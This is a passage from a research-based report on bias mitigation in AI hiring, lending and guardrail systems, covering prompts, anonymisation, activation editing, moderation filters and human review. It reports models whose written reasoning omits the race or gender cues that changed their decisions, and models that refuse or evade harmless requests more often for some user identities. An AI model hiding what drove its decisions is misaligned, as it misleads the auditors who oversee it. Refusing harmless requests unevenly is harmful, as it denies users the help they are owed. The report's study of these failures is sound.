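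*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that firms willing to accept some loss of performance tend to use one of a few rules. They may consider an alternative model if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, if the difference is within the current model's margin of error, or if the alternative still beats an earlier version the firm used. At most lenders, business managers make the final decision and can overrule the fair-lending team. These managers now have less reason to listen to that team, since the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation.

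The margin-of-error rule is the easiest to defend as a minimum, because a firm that cannot tell whether the alternative is less accurate has not shown that adopting it would cost money. When the difference in accuracy is larger than the margin of error, the firm is weighing money against people's access to loans or jobs, and statistics can't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

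A zero-loss rule is even harder to justify when the labels are biased, because measured accuracy is then misleading. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, the rubric model predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embedding model did, but it predicted the original scores more accurately. A university that accepted no loss of measured accuracy would have rejected the rubric model.

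## How can bias be reduced when a language model makes or advises on the decision?

Most methods for reducing bias in scoring models involve changing the training or the cut-off. An employer that screens résumés with a language model has usually bought the model ready-made, so it has no training records to reweight and can't add a penalty during training. If it asks the model for a yes or a no, it has no cut-off to move either. Many of the most capable models are also closed, which means that customers can send text and read the answer but can't inspect or change the model. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that changing the prompt is therefore largely the only option. The prompt is everything the deployer sends, including its instructions and the applicant's file.

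Proxies are also harder to find in free text. A lender can review a scoring model's inputs one at a time, but a résumé may signal race or sex through a name, a college, a hobby or a turn of phrase.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The easiest way to reduce bias is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. This removed most of the bias in early tests, which changed the names on files and added little else. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instruction still worked in prompts more like those an employer would write.

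They took about 120 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female applicant. They then asked seven models whether to interview each one. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed. Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B are open, so anyone can run and modify them. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

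- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a stronger warning against discriminating for or against disadvantaged groups, which mentioned legal consequences for the employer
- a request to look for hidden assumptions and to check that each missing requirement was really necessary
- a long statement of principles, which warned that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

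The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt. The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The table shows the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged across the four instructions. A positive gap means that Black applicants had a higher interview rate.

| Model | Bare prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
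| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The gender gaps were mostly smaller and favoured women. No instruction was best for every model. Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points with the warning against discrimination in either direction and 14.9 points with the request to look for hidden assumptions. Gemini's race gap was 10.8 points with the warning and 5.4 points with the request.

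Asking the closed models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer brought the average race gap below 4 percentage points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test). The gap rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When a model selects few people, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.5.

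These prompts still lacked the detailed job description that real ones have, and nobody knows whether adding one would shrink or widen the gaps. But the experiment shows that a vendor's finding of no bias on a bare prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave in an employer's own system.

Instructing a model not to discriminate can also increase its bias or make it accept or reject nearly everyone. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short made-up profiles. They scored bias from 0 to 50 by how much decisions on otherwise identical profiles varied across four racial groups. When they told Gemma not to discriminate in hiring, its score rose from 8.6 to 20.3. When they told it that ignoring race was "very important", it rejected everyone.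 Similar instructions made Llama accept nearly everyone. A model that rejects everyone shows no difference between groups, so a deployer also has to check the overall selection rate.

### What the written reasons leave out

Deployers may not be able to catch bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where the decisions were measurably biased, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's demographic details. In one example, Claude accepted an engineer with a military background under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Both answers listed the military background and the unpolished format as concerns, but only the rejection treated them as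 decisive.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. A language model reads 30 files and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. It then writes pairs of files that differ in one attribute, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions change more often in one direction than in the other. If they do, the attribute counts as an unmentioned bias when the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, the method found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing as well as race and gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans to members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

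Models sometimes mention the attribute. On the same résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned gender too often to count as silent in four of the six gender tests, though Arcuschin and colleagues counted even a remark that gender was not a factor as a mention. Still, an auditor can't rely on a model to disclose what influenced it. Each explanation may look reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares the decisions on matched files, so a content filter that checks one answer at a time would probably miss it.

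### Removing names and other cues

If telling a model to ignore a cue doesn't work, the deployer can try deleting the cue. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for promotions, mortgages, university places and other benefits. Each pair of files appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but kept the names, the figure fell only to 54.1%. A much smaller difference by ethnicity disappeared when he removed the line stating ethnicity.

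Deleting names as well may not be enough. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to suggest a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest a White one. Despite the anti-bias instructions, the open models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average. The colleges may also suggest prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

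In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés, adding cues to four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. Even when the résumés had no names, 18 models could identify ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them identify gender. The models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking them for explanations sometimes made the bias worse, whereas it had reduced the gap in Karvonen and Marks's test.

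An employer could delete the languages as well, but some jobs require them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) also reports that résumés still reveal applicants' backgrounds after de-identification. Applicants' AI tools may add more cues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers anonymised them and neutralised gendered wording. A model that can identify a group doesn't necessarily use that information, but Tan and colleagues found both identification and use.

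As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest that the deployer replace social details with neutral labels, ask the model the underlying question, and then include that question and its answer when asking about the original text. A recruiter could use this method to have the model assess an applicant's skills before it sees the full résumé. Li and colleagues report that their prompts reduced bias more than earlier ones did. However, the final prompt still contains the social details, so an employer would need to test whether the first answer keeps them from biasing the second.

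### Scoring one applicant at a time

A fixed rubric, like the one Isley and colleagues used for admissions, gives the model less room to weigh an applicant's background. An employer can use a rubric with any closed model by asking the model for years of relevant experience or evidence of a particular skill, then adding up the points outside the model. Staff can check each answer against the résumé. Rubrics work best for factual questions. If a rubric asks how impressive a recommendation letter is, the model's answer may still change with the applicant's name.

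Scoring applicants separately also avoids the order effects that arise in comparisons. In Rozado's tests, the models chose the person presented first 57.2% of the time, an effect about as large as that of gender. *Beyond the Name* shows that this can seriously mislead an auditor. Across 41,717 paired comparisons, forcing the model to pick a winner produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The format and the order of the files caused this result, not genuine bias. Rozado recommends averaging repeated runs with the order randomised. Letting the model declare a tie should also help.

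The wording of the criteria can also introduce bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate how strongly they would recommend jobs to otherwise identical candidates. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't White. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, for instance from regional director to patient care coordinator, so occupational stereotypes may explain part of that result. The titles stayed the same in the race test. An employer that copies its advert into a prompt or rubric should therefore test the advert as well.

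### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that the deployer chooses, such as pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and have the same correct answer. Some vendors offer it for closed models. Karvonen and Marks did not test fine-tuning, but they found that models already treat such pairs almost equally when the prompt lacks realistic context. This suggests that simple examples would give the training little to correct, so the deployer would need examples with realistic context.

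Vendors' alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, can affect groups unevenly. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after alignment. Alignment increased the advantage of women in hiring decisions by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, but it also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. In the one model family with fully public training data, the safety examples contained 34% less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women, and 40% less than for racial groups.

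These percentages start from a very low base. Before alignment, the demographic gaps were small partly because the models were hardly doing the task and barely responded even to qualifications. But the result for disability suggests that fine-tuning a model to close a race or gender gap is risky without testing other groups.

### Editing the model's activations

With an open model, a deployer can try to remove the information about race or gender while the model is running. At each stage of processing, called a layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activation. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which works as follows:

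1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and on texts that signal the other, and average the activations for each. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation so that no single large number dominates, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u along which the groups differ.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
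4. While the model reads an applicant's file, replace every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the White average lies at 3 along the direction for race and the Black average at 1, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 up by 0.9, so both end at 2. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The researchers applied the edit for race and gender in every layer and to every piece of text. A simpler version that set the value to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

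The directions came from a set of synthetic decisions separate from the résumés. The next table shows the results with Meta's details in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before and after (points) | MMLU score before and after (%) | Interview rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
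| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 73.2 → 69.5 | 53.5 → 67.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 77.3 → 76.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 75.7 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 79.3 |

Editing also shrank the gap in the college test, even though the directions for race came from texts that never used those colleges to signal race. This is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

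The averages make the edit look a little better than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B still accepted women at a rate 5.4 points higher than men. The edit also changed overall interview rates. Gemma-3 12B accepted a larger share of both groups than it had of Black applicants before the edit, while Mistral closed its gap by accepting fewer Black applicants. An employer would have to decide whether it wanted those changes.

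Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different edit. They looked for a part of the activation that carried race by testing whether replacing that part with another applicant's had the same effect on the decision as replacing the name. In Gemma 2B, the part they found took up 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. Replacing it with its average across races cut the bias score by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. Deleting it cut the score by 81% in admissions, but made the model reject every applicant in hiring.

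The edit developed for admissions also worked on hiring, where it cut the score by 63%. It failed when the prompt listed the same facts as bullet points instead of in sentences, and the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. The Llama model gave weaker results throughout. Karvonen and Marks used much larger models, a single direction for race instead of hundreds of dimensions, and edits in every layer instead of one. Any of these differences might explain why their method carried over better to new prompts. Until someone tests the differences separately, a deployer should repeat its tests whenever the prompt format changes.

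An auditor with access to an open model can also look for hidden demographic influence, even if the model approves both groups equally often. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for credit decisions that takes the difference between the model's activations for two groups, adds it to the activations as the model processes an application, and counts how many decisions change.

### Which groups do language models favour?

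Karvonen and Marks found that every sizeable gap favoured Black and female applicants, but other studies have found gaps in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest comparison across generations of models, tested 14 models on the same paired profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Some favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, or women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

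By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men when the researchers asked language models for a salary estimate. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. In all ten combinations of model and assigned role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

| Study | Models and test | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
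| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, yes or no, names only | White and male names with GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or no gap, with later models |
| Karvonen and Marks | Models from 2024–25, yes or no, company details | Black and female applicants |
| Wang and colleagues | 29 models, group stated openly | Black and female candidates; disabled candidates did worse |
| Rozado | 20 models, choice between two people | Women; little difference by ethnicity |
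| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimates, several cues at once | Men |
| Nguyen and Tan | Two small models, brief profiles | White and Asian applicants with Gemma; Asian and Latino applicants with Llama |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Six small models, loaded job adverts | Men and White candidates |
| Tan and colleagues | 18 models, anonymised Singapore résumés | Chinese and Caucasian men |

One explanation is that vendors overcorrected when they trained models against the past discrimination reflected in internet text. Gao and colleagues favour this account, though they tested only one model from 2023. The before-and-after comparison by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changes the training but not the model's architecture. Karvonen and Marks also tested a narrower idea, that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when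 they deleted that language.

Model size alone does not seem to explain the exceptions. Two of the studies that found disadvantages for Black applicants or women used small models, but the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' tests came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as one of Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models.

The question put to the model probably matters more. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what people earn, and men earn more on average, so a model may reproduce that difference even if its training discourages it from rejecting women. Keita and colleagues changed gendered descriptions as well as names, and the descriptions may themselves affect an estimate. The Singapore result suggests that training aimed at American concerns about race may not help with ethnic groups elsewhere. Rozado found that it also matters whether the decision brings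 a benefit or a harm. When he asked who should be laid off or evicted, the models' preference for women almost vanished, and they picked men 51.3% of the time.

These explanations are compatible, and a deployer can't predict from them which group its own system will favour. It should test for gaps in both directions, because a gap in favour of a historically disadvantaged group still treats individuals unequally. The tests should also cover disability, which most of these studies left out.

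### When the model favours its own writing

Language models can also favour applicants whose résumés contain text the model wrote. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new summaries for 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. Self-preference, measured as the difference between the two summaries' chances of being chosen, adjusted for quality, was 82% for GPT-4o, 79% for Llama 3.3 70B and 72% for DeepSeek-V3. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries.

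Telling the model not to consider who wrote the text reduced the bias to 61% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama and 60% for DeepSeek. A majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones reduced the bias to 30% or below for all three. But the two small models can outvote the large one, so an employer should check that the vote still selects the better candidate. Use of a particular AI tool isn't a protected attribute, but the bias could cause disparate impact if some groups use these tools less. An audit that varies only race and sex in otherwise identical files would miss it.

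### What a deployer can do with a closed model

The deployer of a closed model can write instructions, remove cues, score applicants separately, randomise their order and combine several models. It can fine-tune only if the vendor allows it, and it can't edit activations without switching to an open model. It can also choose between models and prompts, much as a lender searches for a less discriminatory alternative. Paired tests and the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues don't require access to the model's internals.

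The search for a prompt has to cover several groups at once. With Meta's details in the prompt, the short legal reminder gave GPT-4o its smallest race gap of the four instructions, 1.3 points, but a gender gap of 7.9 points, as large as with any of the others. An employer that had tested only for race would have picked that reminder. With only about 120 résumés, some of these differences are noise, so the chosen prompt needs a second test on new résumés.

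The test should use the complete prompt the employer will run, including the company description, job advert and selection target. The employer should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone edits the prompt. An agent that finds candidates, writes to them and ranks their replies needs a separate test at each step, because equal treatment in the final ranking can't help people the agent never contacted.

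## What do guardrails block, and do they treat all users alike?

Deployers can choose prompts and run paired tests before a system goes live, while guardrails act on each message once the system is running. Guardrails mainly check for abuse, leaked personal data and forbidden actions, so they miss most biased decisions. They can also add bias by wrongly blocking some groups of users more often than others.

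### One request through a deployed assistant

Suppose a customer tells a bank's assistant that a shop has charged her card twice, and asks for $80 back.

Her message first reaches an input classifier, a model that only decides whether text is acceptable. Products differ in what they return. OpenAI's moderation service gives a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives each category a severity from 0 to 7, according to *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026). *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guardrails, notes that some services, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, expose no confidence score. If there is a score, the bank can choose its own cut-off. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup where software handles the clear cases and people review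 those near the cut-off.

The bank's own rules come next, and they are ordinary software. One rule might mask anything that looks like a card number, and another might send a prepared reply to any message that mentions a lawsuit. When the assistant looks up the customer's transactions, retrieval limits let it fetch only the records her login allows her to see.

The main model then drafts a reply or refuses, because vendors train models to turn down some requests. The customer can't tell such a refusal from a block by a separate filter. An output classifier checks the draft and can pass it, block it or have the model write another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that the system may have to hold back the text during this check, which makes the customer wait longer.

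To pay the refund, the model has to call another program. A permission check looks at the account, the amount and the customer's rights, then allows the payment, denies it or requires approval. Fixed rules can make most of these decisions. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard against unauthorised access to web applications. Fixed rules made 88–90% of the guard's decisions, and a language model made the rest. The guard blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests from a traffic generator. Cases that a check can't settle go to a member of staff.

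A permission check that uses only account facts does not depend on how the customer writes, although a rule such as a minimum account age could still cause a disparate impact. The classifiers and the main model respond to wording, so a customer's dialect or stated identity is most likely to matter there.

### Why a message filter misses biased decisions

The hypothetical employer's screening model selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 32 of 100 from group B. If an assistant writes courteous rejection letters to the other 118 applicants, an output classifier will check each letter separately and flag none of them, because the disparity appears only in the totals.

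Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) point out in *Attention Speaks Volumes* that content filters don't apply to bias that involves no harmful language. One of their test prompts describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Neither answer is offensive, but a model that nearly always picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guardrail models were accurate on hateful and toxic content but poor at detecting stereotypes about demographic groups, even when the text stated them openly.

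Refusals can also mislead a tester. *Silenced Biases* (2025) examined the answers that models' learned refusals hide, using questions such as who is most likely to be a terrorist. An even-handed model choosing among ten groups would pick each about 10% of the time, but in the worst cases models picked one group roughly 80% to 90% of the time. A deployer that gets a refusal to such a question therefore learns little about how the model will rank applicants.

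### Checks that compare cases

To catch unequal decisions, a guardrail has to compare one case with another or at least control what the model can use.

A company can run the paired test on live cases and send a case to a person if its two versions get different decisions. *LangFair* (2025), a software package for testing language models, includes measures that compare the responses to such pairs. The check at least doubles the number of model calls, and it can't detect a proxy, such as a postcode, that is the same in both versions.

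Blocking forbidden inputs takes fewer resources. LangFair can search prompts for words that refer to protected groups, and a deployer could stop or edit any prompt that contains one. Proxies, which point to a protected group without naming it, would still get through. The block could also harm the people it is meant to protect, for example by deleting a customer's statement that she is deaf and needs a written reply instead of a phone call.

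Only a running group-rate alarm measures disparate impact directly, by counting outcomes by group and alerting staff when the gap passes a limit. The deployer needs to know or estimate each person's group and have enough cases. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per group, the gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates averaged 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. With 400 cases per group, it was still 4.6 points. They calculate that detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per group, and that a 5-point difference takes about 800. A daily check has many chances to set off a false alarm, so it needs a stricter limit than a single test does.

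### What a 2% error rate means

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% break its policy. The input classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

correct blocks = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

wrong blocks = 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

More than two-thirds of the blocked messages are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber the others by 99 to 1.

Now suppose 10,000 of the messages are in a dialect with a 4% false positive rate, and that speakers of the dialect break the policy no more often than anyone else.

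| | Other customers | Dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Messages that break policy | 900 | 100 |
| Correct blocks | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong blocks | 1,782 | 396 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 69% | 81% |

Dialect speakers send 10% of the messages but receive 18% of the wrong blocks. The bank could easily overlook this, because their 4% false positive rate raises the overall rate only from 2% to 2.2%. The difference is larger for customers who write often. If errors were independent, a customer who sent 20 harmless messages would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block at a 2% rate and a 56% chance at a 4% rate.

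Some blocked customers will rephrase and try again, but others will give up. The assistant will never have considered their refund requests, so they won't appear in the bank's figures on who gets a refund. A group-rate alarm should therefore count blocked messages as well as final decisions.

### Dialect and language

Some filters' false positive rates can double when the same prompts are written in another dialect. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators, using GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 standard American English prompts in five dialects each. The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was about the same as for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at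 8.0%. Random typos had almost no effect on the false positive rate, even when they changed the text's embedding as much as the dialect did, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gap.

OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

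Kim and colleagues also retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T. The average gap in false positives was 11.5 points when they trained it only on standard English, and fell to under 0.2 points when just 1% of the training examples were in dialect. That result is probably too optimistic, because the same machine translation produced both the training and test prompts, and no native speakers checked them. Moving the cut-off is a weaker remedy. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American English at every cut-off except the extremes.

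To compare performance across languages, Sabadin and colleagues gave five open systems harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The table shows part of the results for two of the systems, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard (a moderation model, separate from the *Poly-Guard* comparison).

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
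|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both systems had their lowest false positive rate in Hindi. An audit that reported only false positives would therefore make Hindi speakers appear to fare best, although the filters missed far more of the hate written in their language. The test was harder than ordinary use because vendors built these models to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds safety-detection systems. However, *AfriGuard* (2026) also found a gap between languages. Its small guardrail models did better in English even though they were trained on both English and African-language text.

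### Words that name a group

Many filters flag text as hateful because it names a group. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. In one test, Google's Natural Language service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The statements came from a partly machine-written dataset. Across that whole dataset, Perspective, another Google service, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech.

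In customer service, a filter with this weakness is likely to block some complaints of discrimination, which are among those a company most needs to read. People making these complaints usually have to name their group and may have to repeat what someone said to them.

### Refusals by the main model

A model may also refuse more often after a user states an identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some runs, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the White user, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean user. Qwen 3 VL 8B did not refuse any user.

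Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. In the others it avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. A deployer that searches its logs for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss nearly all of these indirect refusals.

Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect gets past the model's caution, because Gemma rarely refused instructions in African American or Singapore English. But those prompts also didn't state the user's identity. Gemma evaded 630 prompts when the user said he was Black. When the user stated no identity, it evaded 95 in standard English, 116 in African American English and 16 in Singapore English. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from leaving out the identity, and only Singapore English shows a clear further reduction.

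Refusal rates can also vary with a user's political identity and race. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of questions from users with conservative profiles, 1.6 times the rate for liberal ones. The model's refusal rates differed by 17 percentage points across racial groups.

Other studies vary the group that the request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested refused most often when the request named Jews or Muslims and least often when it named Taoists. Frequent refusals protect a group from abusive requests, but they also deny its members help when the request is harmless. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B responded to the harmless sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by saying it could not give an answer that might seem discriminatory.

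### How well do current products work?

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or harmed the organisation running it. The researchers, who work for the AI company Giskard, also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, which a good guardrail should leave alone. The guardrails included general language models instructed to look for the kinds of failure in the dataset.

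| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 34 | 17 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The paper's false positive rates differ because they divide by the number of conversations flagged instead of by 68. Over a third of the incidents involved false information, which a content filter can't recognise without access to the facts. The general models had the advantage of instructions written for this dataset, and GPT-4o had drafted the corrected versions. Even so, the results suggest a capable model with a specific policy can do better than a ready-made filter, though at a higher cost per message.

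Vendors' own accounts are more favourable. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* says that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets assembled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Both results may be right, since GuardBench tests whether a model recognises harmful prompts and responses, while many of RealHarm's failures involve no harmful language. A product can also block too much on one test and miss too much on another. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guardrail models, found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. On RealHarm, ShieldGemma missed 44 of the 68 failures and wrongly flagged only 12 corrected versions.

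Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven benchmarks so that about half the items were harmful. GPT-5.4-mini was right 86% of the time, with a false positive rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%. At those rates, it would correctly block about 800 of the bank's 100,000 messages and wrongly block about 9,600. Four dedicated guardrail models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more harmful content in categories outside their documented coverage.

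Ordinary messages are usually easier to judge than benchmark items, which are often written to resemble harmful messages. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guardrail blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries in real traffic. That is still about twice the rate in the bank example.

A deployer can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested five configurations of a guardrail for AI agents on 2,000 messages, about half of which the guardrail should have blocked. The basic version wrongly blocked 37 messages and wrongly approved 249. Adding a list of permitted requests cut wrong approvals to 99 without increasing wrong blocks, and a refined version cut wrong approvals to 47. Combining permitted and forbidden lists left only 20 wrong approvals but raised wrong blocks to 82.

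A bank can't tell from these overall figures whether a product treats its customers alike. It would have to run harmless messages from each language and dialect group through the whole system and count how many are blocked. It would need about 1,100 messages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 4% false positive rate.

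## Does a human reviewer catch biased outputs?

Many deployers have a person approve the decisions that an AI system proposes, an arrangement often called a human in the loop. This reviewer can overrule the system and is expected to notice and correct unfair recommendations. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) says that people can greatly reduce bias by overriding automated decisions, but their choices can also make it worse. Human review is common in hiring. In a survey mentioned in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it.

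The hypothetical employer asks a recruiter to check the 118 rejections its screening model proposes. At ten minutes a file, this takes about 20 hours. She needs to see more than the score, because a score alone gives her no grounds for disagreeing. She also has to know how the model treats whole groups, be willing to contradict a tool her employer has paid for, and have no stronger bias of her own. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

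### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems the system fails to flag.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in a hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 members of the US public recruited online. For each decision, participants read a job description and the résumés of five men. Four were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three men, so unless they chose the unqualified one, they had to favour one racial group by two to one.

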